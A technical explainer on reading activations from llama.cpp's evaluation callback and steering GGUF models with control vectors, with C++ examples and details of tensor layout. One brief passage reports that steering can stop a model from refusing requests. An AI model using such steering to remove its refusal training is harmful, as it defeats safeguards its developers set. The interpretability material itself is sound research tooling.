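# Reading and steering activations in llama.cpp and GGUF model runtimes

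## llama.cpp, GGUF files and the activations inside a running model

llama.cpp is a free program, written in C and C++, that runs large language models on ordinary computers, from laptops to desktop machines with a gaming graphics card. It does its arithmetic through ggml, a library from the same project for computing with tensors (arrays of numbers with a shape and a type), and it loads models from files in a format called GGUF. Many people who run a language model at home use llama.cpp, either directly or inside a desktop application built around it.

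Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside language models, mostly use Python and the PyTorch library, where a few lines of code can read or change a model's intermediate results. That code doesn't work on a model running in llama.cpp, which instead provides an evaluation callback for reading intermediate results and control vectors for changing them.

### One token in one layer

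A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A demonstration program in llama.cpp (2024) prints a model's intermediate results as the model computes them. The program's documentation shows the first few results for phi-2, a small Microsoft model, with the prompt "hello".

The model starts by looking the token up in a table with 51,200 rows, one for each entry in its vocabulary. The row for "hello" has 2,560 numbers, and the first three are −0.0181, 0.0272 and 0.0272. The second and third are probably equal because this copy of phi-2 stores its weights, the numbers set by training, in 4 bits, which can represent only sixteen different values. The vector then passes through phi-2's 32 layers, which all have the same design but different weights.

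Each layer has two main parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. Phi-2 rescales the token's vector and multiplies it by a weight matrix, which gives 7,680 numbers, split into three vectors of 2,560 called the query, the key and the value. Multiplying this token's query with an earlier token's key gives a score for how much the earlier token matters here, and attention adds up the tokens' values, weighted by their scores. The model does this in 32 parallel "heads", each using its own 80-number slice of the query, key and value.

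The second part, the feed-forward block, works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it wider, applies a simple non-linear function, then multiplies by another matrix to bring it back to 2,560 numbers.

Neither part replaces the token's vector. Each computes a change and adds it. If *x* is the vector that enters a layer, then in the most common design, leaving out the rescaling,

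*h* = *x* + attention(*x*)
*y* = *h* + feedforward(*h*)

and *y* goes on to the next layer. (Phi-2 departs from this slightly: both of its parts work from *x*, and the layer adds both results at once.) The name for this running sum, the vector that each token carries from layer to layer, is the residual stream. llama.cpp gives the residual stream a label at the point where it leaves a layer: `l_out-5` is the layer output of layer 5, counting from zero.

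An activation is any number or vector that the model computes for a token while producing its output. The 2,560 numbers of the residual stream are activations, and so are the queries, the keys and the other intermediate values. The weights are not activations, because they stay the same for every prompt.

### Reading and steering

Reading means recording activations in order to study them. For example, llama.cpp includes an importance-matrix tool, imatrix, that runs a model over ordinary text and measures the activations entering each weight matrix. The code in *imatrix : offload to GPU support* squares each activation and adds it to a running total, which doesn't change the model's answers. A large total marks a part of the matrix that contributes a lot to the result, and the program that later shrinks the model can preserve that part more accurately.

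Researchers more often read activations to learn what they represent. *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a post on the blog VGEL.ME by the programmer Theia Vogel, traces the idea to an October 2023 paper from the Center for AI Safety and others, who computed directions for traits such as power-seeking. A direction is a vector with as many entries as the activation. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products gives a number that is high when they point the same way. This number roughly measures how much of the trait is present.

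Steering uses the same kind of direction to change what the model does. Goedecke, in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, gives an example that anyone can picture. Run a hundred prompts through a model twice, the second time with the words "respond tersely" at the end of each. Subtract the first set of activations from the second, and what remains is a direction for terseness. Add it to the same layer while the model answers some new prompt, and in theory the answer comes out short, although nobody asked for a short one. In symbols, the steered activation is

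*h′* = *h* + *s* · *v*

where *v* is the direction and *s* the steering strength. A negative *s* pushes the other way. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024) reports tests of this on Meta's Llama 2 Chat models, with the vector added at every token position after the user's prompt. Behaviour changed significantly, even on top of finetuning and a system prompt, and the loss in general ability was small.

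Goedecke is not very optimistic about steering as a practical tool. He thinks prompting beats most simple uses of it, because someone who wants short answers can ask for them. Readers of his post gave a good counterexample, which he added at the end. Steering can stop a model from refusing requests, a trained behavior that prompting often can't change. One of those readers was antirez, the developer of DwarfStar 4, a cut-down version of llama.cpp that runs a single model and has steering built in.

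Steering is also useful in research. Reading can show that an activation correlates with a behaviour, but many activations do so without causing it. If adding the direction changes the behaviour, that is much stronger evidence that the model uses the direction.

### Why a Python hook does not work here

In PyTorch, a model is a collection of Python objects, with one object for each layer. A hook is a function, written by the user, that runs when the model reaches a chosen point in its computation. This one reads and steers at the same time:

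```python
saved = []

def hook(layer, inputs, output):
    saved.append(output.detach().clone())   # reading: keep a copy
    return output + 4.0 * direction         # steering: pass on a changed version

handle = model.layers[15].register_forward_hook(hook)
```

The last line attaches the function to layer 15. From then on, whenever PyTorch has finished computing that layer, it calls `hook` with the layer's output. Because the function returns something, PyTorch puts the returned value in the output's place, and layer 16 receives the steered version. Without the `return` line the hook only reads. (Layers in real models often return several things together, so working code tends to be a line or two longer.)

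llama.cpp has no object for layer 15. For each batch of tokens its C++ code builds a compute graph, an ordered list of operations such as "multiply these two matrices" or "add these two vectors", each of which produces a tensor. Hugging Face's *Introduction to ggml* describes the graph as an order of computation that goes to a backend, which is the code that runs operations on one kind of device: the CPU, an Nvidia card through CUDA, an Apple chip through Metal. A scheduler divides the graph into splits, each of them a stretch that runs on a single backend. In the phi-2 example the graph had 1,225 nodes and two splits.

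The backend then runs its split in compiled code. Control never returns to Python between layers, and "layer 15" exists only as a suffix on the names of some tensors. Calling llama.cpp from Python doesn't change this, because the Python packages pass the tokens to the same compiled library and collect the scores for the next token at the end.

For speed, ggml allocates no memory while a model runs. *Understanding ggml, from the ground up* (2025) compares this design to TensorFlow's static graphs, and the ggml documentation lists predictable response times as the benefit. The design makes activations harder to read, because the tensors share a block of memory set aside in advance (105 MiB on the graphics card in the phi-2 run) and later results can overwrite earlier ones. A PyTorch user can keep a tensor for as long as the machine has room for it, but in llama.cpp most intermediate results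 are gone by the time the model has produced its token, unless something copied them out first.

### What a GGUF file holds

A GGUF file holds the model's settings (such as its family, number of layers and layer width), the tokenizer that turns text into tokens, and the weights. The weights are stored as tensors, each with a name, a shape and a number format. For example, the tensor `blk.0.attn_norm.weight` in phi-2 holds the weights that rescale the vector before attention in the first layer.

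GGUF files can also hold data other than language models. In March 2024, a contributor named Ondřej Čertík recommended GGUF in the commit log of llama.cpp (2024) as a faster alternative to `npz`, the usual file format for arrays in Python. Control vectors are stored in GGUF files too. The loading code in llama.cpp's *llama : add support for control vectors* reads tensors named `direction.1`, `direction.2` and so on, one for each steered layer.

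A GGUF model file contains no program for running the model. llama.cpp reads the model family's name from the file's metadata and uses the matching C++ routine to build the computation graph. The file therefore has nowhere to attach a hook, and any change to the computation has to be made in llama.cpp's code or through a feature it already supports.

Most GGUF files that people download hold quantized weights, which are stored in fewer bits than the original model used and so have some rounding error. People running models at home accept this error because they are short of memory. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 GB at 16 bits per weight but only about 3.5 GB at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary graphics card.

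### How the two routes came about

The evaluation callback is a user-supplied function that llama.cpp calls as it computes the graph, letting the user read tensors. It was added because of a problem with imatrix, a tool used in quantization. In January 2024, imatrix collected its data inside the CPU's matrix-multiplication code, which did not run when a graphics card did the multiplication. On 14 January, ikawrakow (2024) complained in *Add importance matrix calculation to non-CPU back-ends* that the tool was slow on the CPU and returned an empty result when built with CUDA.

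Georgi Gerganov, who leads the project, proposed that users pass in a function, which llama.cpp would call with the result of each node in the computation graph. He worried about the overhead of moving so much data off the graphics card. Another developer, slaren, replied that the function could receive a reference to the tensor and fetch its contents only when needed, so ignored tensors would add very little overhead on CUDA. The first version confirmed this on CUDA but slowed Metal down a lot, because the computation had to stop and restart at every node. Gerganov then let the function specify in advance which nodes it needed, so that the scheduler could run the others together. llama.cpp's *Commit Graph* (2024) dates the callback, pull request 4935, to 17 January 2024. The new imatrix tool, pull request 4957, followed seven minutes later and was the first to use the callback.

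The second route came from interpretability work. A control vector in llama.cpp is a set of directions, one per layer, that the program adds to the layer outputs. Vogel, who had demonstrated the technique on Mistral-7B in a blog post, wrote the code, which went into llama.cpp as pull request 5970 on 15 March 2024. It added three command-line options, which load a control vector, load one with a chosen steering strength, and limit steering to a range of layers. Users could now steer a model without writing code, but reading activations through the callback has always required it.

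Vogel changed llama.cpp's graph-building code in only one place. Each model family has its own routine for building the graph, so the other families needed separate changes, and full support took a long time. Build b8416, released in 2026, added control vectors to the Qwen3.5 and Qwen-Next models and to "the rest of the models" that still lacked them. Older builds may not support control vectors for every model.

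Two companion programs made the routes easier to use. One of them, *eval-callback* by Pierrick Hymbert, printed the phi-2 numbers above. Hymbert first called it gguf-debug and renamed it in pull request 6576 (phymbert, 2024), shortly before it joined the main code on 11 April 2024. It prints every operation along with a sample of the data, so it is useful to run first but poorly suited to collecting activations in bulk.

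With Vogel's code, llama.cpp could apply a control vector but not make one. Pull request 7514 added the other program, llama.cpp's *cvector-generator* (2024), on 15 June 2024 to make them. It works directly on GGUF models, so someone with only a quantized file can produce a vector without PyTorch. Ten days later, pull request 8069 added a second, simpler method based on averages.

Both routes remain, though much of the code around them has been rewritten. llama.cpp's *cvector-generator* is still in Debian's source archive for build 7965, with the same instructions for use. In build 8064, llama.cpp's *eval-callback.cpp* still passes its function to the scheduler, although the function is now in code that several programs share. In April 2026, llama.cpp's *examples : disable cb_eval callback for --save-logits* turned the callback off by default for one use of a debugging program, because people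 who wanted only the model's final scores were also getting pages of tensors.

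## How the evaluation callback hands over a tensor

llama.cpp calls the user's evaluation callback many times during a single pass through the model. Build 8064 still uses the form that ggml introduced in January 2024:

```c
bool callback(struct ggml_tensor * t, bool ask, void * user_data);
```

The first argument, `t`, is a compute graph node that represents an operation and the tensor that holds its result. The last, `user_data`, points to any data the user's program keeps between calls, such as a buffer for the saved numbers.

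llama.cpp calls the function at two points, distinguished by the `ask` argument. When `ask` is true, the backend hasn't computed the tensor yet, and the scheduler uses the function's return value to determine whether the user wants it. When `ask` is false, the result is ready and the function can copy it. Gerganov added the earlier call after the first version slowed Metal down.

The example program in llama.cpp stores a pointer to the callback function in `params.cb_eval` and a pointer to its data in `params.cb_eval_user_data` before loading the model. The callback can't be registered for a single layer, so it receives every node in the graph and has to pick out the right ones by name.

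### The scheduler's loop

Without a callback, the scheduler takes the splits in order. For each one, it copies in the inputs it needs from other backends, then gives the whole split to the split's own backend to compute. With a callback, it still takes the splits in order but may divide a split into several groups of consecutive nodes. The loop below is a simplified version of ggml's, taken from an undated copy in the sister project whisper.cpp. The January 2024 original has the same structure.

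```
for each split:
    copy the split's inputs to its backend
    if there is no callback:
        start computing the whole split
        go on to the next split

    first = 0
    while first < number of nodes in the split:
        last = first
        need = callback(node[last], ask = true)
        while not need and node[last] is not the split's final node:
            last = last + 1
            need = callback(node[last], ask = true)

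        start computing node[first] to node[last]
        synchronize the backend
        if need and callback(node[last], ask = false) returns false:
            leave this split
        first = last + 1

return success
```

Graphics cards work asynchronously, so the program queues operations and continues while the card runs them. The synchronize step waits until the backend has completed all pending operations, according to ggml's backend interface. Without that wait, the callback could copy a tensor that the card had not finished writing.

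The phi-2 run from the previous section has 1,225 nodes in two splits, with all 32 layers on the graphics card. If the callback returns true only for `l_out-13`, the output of the fourteenth layer, the scheduler calls it for each node of the large split in order and gets false for a few hundred nodes before reaching `l_out-13`. The scheduler then computes everything up to and including that node in one run, waits for the computation to finish, and calls the callback again with the finished tensor. After that, it calls the callback for each remaining node, gets false each time, and computes the rest of the split in a second run.

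That makes 1,226 calls but only three runs of computation, including the small split, compared with two when no callback is attached. The calls add little overhead because each one compares a short name, but the stops add more.

The scheduler synchronizes after every run, including a final run that ends without a requested node, so a callback that always returns false still causes one wait per split. The calls that check whether to save a tensor from layer 14 begin only after the callback has finished copying layer 13. The callback can therefore use earlier outputs to choose which later ones to save, for example by inspecting layer 13 to decide whether to save layer 20.

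### Copying `l_out-13`

A callback that saves one layer output is short:

```cpp
struct recorder {
    std::vector<float> data;
    int64_t width  = 0;
    int64_t tokens = 0;
};

static bool save_layer_13(ggml_tensor * t, bool ask, void * user_data) {
    if (ask) {
        return strcmp(t->name, "l_out-13") == 0;
    }
    auto * rec  = (recorder *) user_data;
    rec->width  = t->ne[0];
    rec->tokens = t->ne[1];
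    rec->data.resize(ggml_nelements(t));
    ggml_backend_tensor_get(t, rec->data.data(), 0, ggml_nbytes(t));
    return true;
}
```

The second half runs only for the tensor that the first half accepted, so it doesn't need to check the name again. A callback that accepts several tensors would need to check it to tell them apart. The code assumes that the tensor holds 32-bit floats, which is normal for layer outputs even when the file's weights are quantized. In the phi-2 run, which used a 4-bit file, the first result has the type `f32`.

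`ggml_backend_tensor_get` copies the tensor's data into ordinary memory. Its arguments are the tensor, the destination, a starting offset in bytes and the number of bytes to copy. The function is needed because the tensor may not be in ordinary memory. On a CUDA card, `t->data` is an address in the card's memory, and CPU code that reads from it directly will normally crash. When a model is too big for the card, some layers run on the card and the rest on the CPU, so one callback can receive tensors from both in a single pass.

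The stock callback in llama.cpp's *debug.cpp* (build 8064) tests the tensor's buffer with `ggml_backend_buffer_is_host`. If the buffer is in host memory, which the CPU can read directly, the callback uses `t->data`. Otherwise it copies the tensor first. A recorder can skip this test and always call `ggml_backend_tensor_get`, because it has to copy the numbers anyway and, as an older copy of ggml shows, the function does a plain memory copy for tensors in CPU memory. The same code checks that the requested bytes lie inside the tensor and stops the program with "tensor read out of bounds" if they don't. Stopping is inconvenient, but it prevents the recorder from silently saving data from a neighbouring tensor.

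An asynchronous version, `ggml_backend_tensor_get_async`, would let the copy run in the background, but it requires the backend, which the callback doesn't receive as an argument. A developer's note next to the synchronize line in ggml proposes passing the backend to the callback so that users could decide whether to wait.

#### Dimensions run backwards

ggml lists a tensor's dimensions in the opposite order to PyTorch. The phi-2 printout gives the embedding table as `{2560, 51200, 1, 1}`, width first and vocabulary second, where PyTorch would give `[51200, 2560]`. A layer output for 512 tokens in a 4,096-wide model is therefore `{4096, 512, 1, 1}`, with the width in `ne[0]` and the number of tokens in `ne[1]`.

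The numbers are in the same order in memory as in a PyTorch or NumPy array of shape `(512, 4096)`, with the first token's 4,096 numbers followed by the second token's. Only the dimension labels differ. Someone who loads the saved data into NumPy should reshape it to `(tokens, width)`. Reshaping to `(width, tokens)` raises no error, because the total number of elements is the same, but the rows then hold the wrong numbers.

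The exact position of any entry comes from the tensor's strides, the array `nb`, which holds the distance in bytes between neighbours along each dimension. The formula in *debug.cpp* is

byte position = *i₃*·nb[3] + *i₂*·nb[2] + *i₁*·nb[1] + *i₀*·nb[0]

For the layer output above, nb[0] is 4 bytes and nb[1] is 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 bytes. Entry 100 of token 7 (counting both from zero) is at byte offset 7 × 16,384 + 100 × 4 = 115,088. Some tensors in the graph are rearranged views of others, and entries next to each other along their first dimension may be far apart in memory. For those tensors, only the strides reliably give an entry's location.

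Strides also allow partial copies. Many steering methods use only the activation of a prompt's last token, and this line copies just that:

```cpp
ggml_backend_tensor_get(t, dst, (t->ne[1] - 1) * t->nb[1], t->nb[1]);
```

#### Copy now, because the memory is about to be reused

Saving the pointer `t` and reading the numbers after the model has finished usually gives wrong values with no warning, because ggml can reuse a tensor's memory once no remaining operation needs it. ggml's allocator also lets some operations run in place, writing the result directly over an input. Addition is one of them, and each layer adds its results to the residual stream, so one layer's output can overwrite the previous layer's.

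The tensor is safe to read during the data call because the run ended at the wanted node and nothing after it has executed. Once the callback returns, the scheduler starts the next run, which may overwrite the tensor. During the data call, the callback can also read the wanted node's inputs through `t->src[0]` and `t->src[1]`, unless the operation ran in place and overwrote one of them.

### What reading costs

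The amount of data is easy to work out. A layer output with 4,096 numbers for each of 512 tokens, at 4 bytes a number, is

4,096 × 512 × 4 = 8,388,608 bytes = 8 MiB

and all 32 layers of such a model come to 256 MiB. That fits in memory without trouble for one prompt. A thousand prompts of that length fill 250 GiB, which is more than most home computers have free. Saving only the last token cuts the figure to 16 KiB per layer, or 512 KiB per prompt for all 32 layers, and the thousand prompts then take about half a gigabyte.

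Copying the data off the graphics card is fast by comparison. A PCIe 4.0 graphics slot carries up to about 32 GB a second, so 256 MiB could take under 10 milliseconds.

Breaking the graph into pieces also slows evaluation, by an amount that depends on the number of pieces. Reading one output per layer divides the phi-2 graph into 34 pieces, while a callback that accepts every node divides it into 1,225. At each boundary, the card finishes its queued work and sits idle until the program has copied the data and sent the next piece. Since the callback runs inside the call that evaluates the model, anything slow in it, such as writing to disk, holds up the whole computation. It is better to keep the data in memory and write it to disk after `llama_decode`, the function that runs a batch, has returned.

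ikawrakow's timings give a rough sense of scale, although he timed ordinary splits and not a callback. He was generating text in his own fork of llama.cpp, with part of a mixture-of-experts model running on the CPU, and broke down an overhead of 16%. Copying data back and forth was negligible. Starting the CPU threads at each of 25 splits per token took about 2.3% in total, or roughly 0.1% per start. If a callback's stops take about as long, 32 of them would add some 3% to the time for a token, and 1,225 would more than double it. This estimate is crude because waiting for a graphics card differs from waking CPU threads, and each stop would be a larger share of the total on a small, fast model.

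The number of stops depends on how often the graph runs, not on how many tokens each run processes. In the phi-2 example, processing a 512-token prompt in one batch stops 34 times. Generating 512 tokens one at a time stops 34 times per token, or more than 17,000 times. To get the activations for a model's own answers, it is faster to generate the text without the callback, then process the prompt and answer together in a single batch with the callback attached. The activations should be the same, apart from small rounding differences.

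### Returning false

Returning `false` when `ask` is true means that the user doesn't want this tensor, but returning `false` when `ask` is false stops the computation. A beginner who ends the copying code with `return false`, thinking that nothing more is needed, will cut the computation short.

Stopping deliberately can save work. If a study needs only layer 13 out of 32, computing the 18 layers after it is wasted work, more than half the total. But when the callback returns false, the loop only leaves the current split, then continues with the next one and returns success at the end. According to the comment in the ggml header, "the scheduler will cancel the graph compute" in this case.

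On a model that sits entirely on one card, this makes little difference to the time saved, since a single split contains nearly everything. On a model divided between the card and the CPU, the later splits still run, using whatever numbers the skipped operations left in memory. The loop itself offers a way around this. The callback can set a flag in its own data after copying the tensor it wanted, and start with this line:

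```cpp
if (rec->done) return ask;
```

In every later split, the function then accepts the first node and returns false when it receives that node, so the split ends after one operation. The program has to clear the flag before the next batch.

The next-token scores from a stopped run are meaningless, even though the call returns success. The KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens for reuse, is also incomplete, because the skipped layers never wrote to it. A program that stops a run early should clear the cache before it processes anything else.

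### The stock debug callback

Most people will start with the ready-made callback, `common_debug_cb_eval`, because the example program uses it and it can filter tensors by name. It is adequate for inspecting tensors but poorly suited to collecting data.

This happens because a line in llama.cpp's callback, commented "Always retrieve data", returns true whenever `ask` is true. The callback applies the name filter only in the second call, after the backend has computed the node by itself and synchronized. Printing only `l_out-13` therefore still produces all 1,225 stops in phi-2. On a graphics card, the callback also copies every tensor to ordinary memory, including those the filter has just rejected. Build 7593 behaved the same way, when the function was still inside the example file.

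The wasted copies can be much bigger than the tensor the user wants. When llama.cpp computes attention step by step, the scores for 512 tokens in 32 heads take 512 × 512 × 32 × 4 bytes, or 32 MiB per layer, and they appear twice, before and after softmax. Over 32 layers, that is 2 GiB of copying to read one 8 MiB tensor. Flash attention avoids these score copies by merging the steps into one operation. Moving the name check into the `ask` branch, as `save_layer_13` does, prevents the wasted copies.

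The filters are regular expressions, and llama.cpp's *debug.h* anchors each one at the start of the name but not at the end. In a 32-layer model, the filter `l_out-1` therefore matches eleven tensors, those for layer 1 and layers 10 to 19. The filter `l_out-1$` matches only layer 1. With no filter, the function prints every tensor.

It prints the first three and last three entries along each dimension, plus the sum of all the numbers in the tensor. The sum is useful for comparing two runs, since a difference anywhere in the tensor will usually change it. For quantized tensors, it prints only the name and shape.

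A second version of the function stops the program at the first NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. This helps find the operation that first went wrong when a model produces garbage. The function checks only the tensors that pass the filter, so a narrow filter can miss the NaN's origin. It also exits with code 0, which signals success, so a script that relies on the exit code won't detect the failure.

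### The warm-up run

Before the first real prompt, llama.cpp's shared start-up code normally runs the model once on a dummy input to load the weights into memory. The callback is already attached, so it also receives the tensors from that run.

If a recorder appends to its file, the warm-up run adds extra rows at the beginning, and every later row is matched with the wrong token. A recorder that overwrites its buffer each time isn't affected. The llama.cpp example avoids the problem by setting `params.warmup = false` before it loads the model. A program that needs the warm-up can keep an on/off flag in its own data and turn recording on afterwards.

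### Fused and reordered operations

The loop takes the nodes in the order the split lists them, and several backends now change that order to run faster. llama.cpp's *vulkan* commit, pull request 15850, lets a backend modify each split's graph. The Vulkan backend uses this to group operations that don't depend on each other, so that the graphics card can compute them in parallel. According to the commit message, it reorders the nodes without changing their contents. Metal has a similar step in ggml. On CUDA, reordering is optional and is turned on with `GGML_CUDA_GRAPH_OPT=1`. This setting failed when part of the model was offloaded to the CPU, according to a pull request mirrored by loci-dev (2025).

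Reordering doesn't add or remove nodes, but the callback probably receives them in a different order on different machines. Matching tensors by name is safe, but a recorder that assumes the 500th node is always the same tensor can break when someone changes graphics card or updates llama.cpp.

In fusion, a backend merges neighbouring operations into one, such as a multiplication and the addition that follows it, and never writes the intermediate result to memory. *Vulkan Machine Learning in ggml/llama.cpp* (Bolz, 2026), a talk by an Nvidia engineer, treats fusion as one of the Vulkan backend's main optimizations. Metal's reordering code in ggml keeps a list of fused tensors with each node so that the group stays together. A tensor in the middle of such a group might therefore seem impossible to read.

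The loop should prevent that. The backend receives only the run of nodes ending at the requested one, so it can't merge that node with a later operation and must write out its result. Unrequested tensors earlier in the run can still disappear into a fused group, which does no harm.

Reading a tensor that would otherwise be fused changes the computation slightly. The backend performs two operations instead of one, which takes longer, and the results may differ in the last digits because the fused and separate versions can round differently. This won't matter for most studies. Anyone who needs to be sure can run the same prompt with and without the callback and compare the final next-token scores.

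## Which activations can be read, and how to record them

A callback selects tensors by name. llama.cpp's graph-building code names the results worth labelling by joining a label such as `ffn_norm` to the layer number, giving `ffn_norm-13`. Tensors that belong to no layer, such as the final scores, have no number in their names.

### One layer, in order

The table follows the tokens through a Llama-type model, using the sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has 32 query heads and 8 key and value heads, so four query heads share each key and value head. Shapes are in ggml's order, width first. *T* is the number of tokens computed together, *K* the number of KV cache slots in view, and *R* the number of tokens whose next-token scores the program requested.

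| Tensor | Shape | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `embd` | {4096, T} | each token's row from the embedding table |
| `attn_norm-N` | {4096, T} | residual stream, rescaled for attention |
| `Qcur-N` | {128, 32, T} | queries |
| `Kcur-N`, `Vcur-N` | {128, 8, T} | keys and values |
| `kq_soft_max-N` | {K, T, 32} | attention weights |
| `kqv-N` | {128, T, 32} | each head's weighted sum of values |
| `attn_out-N` | {4096, T} | the change that attention adds |
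| `ffn_inp-N` | {4096, T} | residual stream after attention |
| `ffn_norm-N` | {4096, T} | the same, rescaled for the feed-forward block |
| `ffn_swiglu-N` | {14336, T} | the wide middle of the feed-forward block |
| `ffn_out-N` | {4096, T} | the change that the feed-forward block adds |
| `l_out-N` | {4096, T} | layer output |
| `result_norm` | {4096, R} | last layer output, rescaled |
| `result_output` | {128256, R} | logits, the raw scores for each possible next token |

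Many of these labels come from functions that all model families share, in llama.cpp's *llama graph* (a third-party copy from May 2026). The others come from each family's own file.

Most studies record `l_out`, because it contains everything the model has computed for a token so far. The two changes, `attn_out` and `ffn_out`, help identify which part of a layer produced a feature.

Some model families don't label the attention output, but subtracting `l_out-(N−1)` from `ffn_inp-N` gives the same numbers, apart from rounding. When researchers refer to a model's "neurons", they usually mean the 14,336 entries of `ffn_swiglu`.

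Different tensors can share a name. In the phi-2 printout from build 5882, llama.cpp uses `Qcur-0` first for a flat vector of 2,560 numbers and then for the 80 × 32 array produced by the rotation that encodes the token's position. A recorder that overwrites its buffer keeps the rotated version, which attention uses, while one that appends mixes the two. Checking that `t->op` is `GGML_OP_ROPE` avoids the problem for queries and keys.

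Tensor names also differ between builds and model families. The phi-2 tensor `bqkv-0` from build 5882 would be `wqkv_b-0` in the May 2026 copy, and the looked-up embeddings changed from `inp_embd` to `embd`. llama.cpp's *plamo2.cpp*, the graph for a Japanese model family, labels the end of a layer `ffn_residual`. A callback that looks for a name the graph doesn't contain gets no data and no error, so it helps to print the full list of names once for each new model or build.

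### Mixture-of-experts models

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, has 8 experts per layer and uses 2 per token. The attention tensors and `l_out` keep their names, but the feed-forward tensors get the prefix `ffn_moe_`.

The router's raw scores are in `ffn_moe_logits`, with shape {8, T}, and `ffn_moe_probs` holds them as probabilities. `ffn_moe_topk`, with shape {2, T}, lists the chosen experts as integers. The neurons are in `ffn_moe_swiglu`, with shape {14336, 2, T}, and the combined result is in `ffn_moe_out`.

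The middle dimension of `ffn_moe_swiglu` indexes slots, not experts. Neuron 500 in slot 0 may belong to expert 3 for one token and expert 6 for the next, so the activations are hard to interpret unless the recorder also saves `ffn_moe_topk`.

That tensor is also easy to misread, because it is a view of a longer sorted list of all 8 experts. Its rows, one per token, start 32 bytes apart, but only the first 8 bytes of each belong to the view. Code that assumes tightly packed rows will read the first token's third and fourth choices as the second token's top two. The tensor's strides give the correct positions.

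During the warm-up run, llama.cpp uses every expert, so the tensors are larger than in a real run. `ffn_moe_weighted` normally holds the experts' outputs multiplied by the router's weights, but in Llama 4 it holds the experts' inputs multiplied by those weights.

### Tensors that go missing or change shape

Flash attention is usually on, and it never produces `kq_soft_max` because it merges the scoring steps. The manual page for llama.cpp's *llama-debug* (May 2026) lists "auto" as the default flash-attention setting. In that mode, the code in *llama-context.cpp* builds a trial graph and turns flash attention on if every flash-attention operation would run on the same device as its layer. The same program can therefore record attention weights on one computer but not on another.

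The option `-fa off` brings them back, at some cost in speed. It also rules out a quantized value cache, which requires flash attention. Alternatively, a program can record the rotated queries and keys and compute the weights afterwards. For a Llama-type model, the weight that token *i* gives to an earlier token *j* in one head is

*a*ᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √128)

where the softmax runs over token *i* and everything before it. The queries and keys take 20 KiB per token in each layer. The weights take 128 bytes for every pair of tokens, so for prompts longer than 160 tokens it is smaller to save the queries and keys.

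The last layer often has fewer rows than the others. Computing next-token scores takes a lot of compute, and most programs need them only for the final token of a prompt, so the graph drops the other tokens partway through the last layer. The PLaMo-2 graph drops them just before the feed-forward result joins the residual stream. Llama's graph drops them earlier, right after attention, so in a 32-layer model `ffn_inp-31`, `ffn_out-31` and `l_out-31` all have fewer rows. Recording all 32 layers of a 100-token prompt may therefore produce 31 arrays with 100 rows and one with a single row.

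The program can keep every row by requesting an output for every token in the batch. This also produces a full set of logits for each token, about half a megabyte each in Llama 3.1 8B, or 250 MiB for 512 tokens. If the study doesn't need the last layer, leaving it out of the recording uses less memory.

By default, llama.cpp accepts up to 2,048 tokens in one call but processes them in micro-batches of at most 512. A prompt of 1,300 tokens therefore runs the graph three times, with 512, 512 and 276 tokens, and the callback receives `l_out-13` three times. The `save_layer_13` function from the previous section would keep only the activations for the last 276 tokens. To record all 1,300, the function has to append each piece, or the user can raise the micro-batch limit with `-ub` if the graphics card has enough memory.

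llama.cpp also has an embeddings interface, which returns activations without a callback, but only for the end of the model. It returns `result_norm`, the last layer's output after the final rescaling. If the model uses pooling, the result is one vector for the whole prompt. The debug program adds another step, scaling each vector to length 1 by default, and the option `--embd-normalize -1` turns this off. Without that option, any information in a vector's length is lost.

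### Recording a set for a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. It estimates the probability that a prompt has some property, for example that a statement is true, as

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the activation, *w* and *b* are what the probe learns, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If a probe does well on statements it has not seen, the property can be read from that layer with one dot product.

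To train a probe on labelled statements, people most often record the activation at the last token, because attention can carry information from the whole statement to that position. Every prompt should end with the same token, such as a full stop, or the probe may learn to recognize the endings. Another option is to average the activations over all tokens except the special token that marks the beginning of the text, because its activation is the same in every prompt and often much larger than the rest.

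This callback saves the last token at every layer:

```cpp
struct probe_recorder {
    int64_t width;               // 4096
    std::vector<float> rows;     // 32 * 4096 numbers
};

static bool save_last_token(ggml_tensor * t, bool ask, void * user_data) {
    int  layer;
    char extra;
    if (sscanf(t->name, "l_out-%d%c", &layer, &extra) != 1) return false;
    if (ask || t->ne[1] == 0) return true;

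    auto * rec = (probe_recorder *) user_data;
    ggml_backend_tensor_get(t, rec->rows.data() + layer * rec->width,
                            (t->ne[1] - 1) * t->nb[1], t->nb[1]);
    return true;
}
```

The `%c` rejects names with something after the number, such as `l_out-13 (view)`. With a long prompt, a micro-batch may contain no token whose scores the program requested. The last layer then has no rows, and without the test for zero rows, the copy would start before the beginning of the tensor. Overwriting is correct here because the final micro-batch contains the token that matters.

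The main program then handles one statement at a time:

```cpp
std::fill(rec.rows.begin(), rec.rows.end(), NAN);
llama_memory_clear(llama_get_memory(ctx), true);
llama_decode(ctx, llama_batch_get_one(tokens.data(), tokens.size()));
fwrite(rec.rows.data(), sizeof(float), rec.rows.size(), out);
```

The first line makes a missing layer show up as NaN. Without it, the file would silently contain the previous statement's numbers. The second line empties the KV cache so that the model doesn't treat each statement as a continuation of the one before.

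The result is a plain file of 32-bit floats, which NumPy reads in one line:

```python
X = np.fromfile("statements.f32", dtype=np.float32).reshape(2000, 32, 4096)
```

`X[:, 13, :]` is then the training data for layer 13. A plain file contains no metadata, so a second file should hold the labels in the same order, the token ids, the GGUF file's name and checksum, and the llama.cpp build.

Storage depends mostly on the number of positions:

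| What to save | Size for 2,000 statements |
|---|---|
| Last token, one layer | 33 MB |
| Last token, all 32 layers | 1.05 GB |
| All 40 tokens, one layer | 1.3 GB |
| All 40 tokens, all 32 layers | 42 GB |

Storing 16-bit floats halves these figures. They can't represent values above 65,504, so it is worth checking the largest entry first.

The small number of statements is a bigger problem than disk space. With 4,096 inputs, a linear classifier can perfectly fit almost any labelling of 1,600 training examples, including a random one, so accuracy on the training statements is not evidence that the probe works. The probe needs regularization (a penalty on large weights) and a held-out test set, preferably with topics that don't appear in training.

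### Checking the recording against Python

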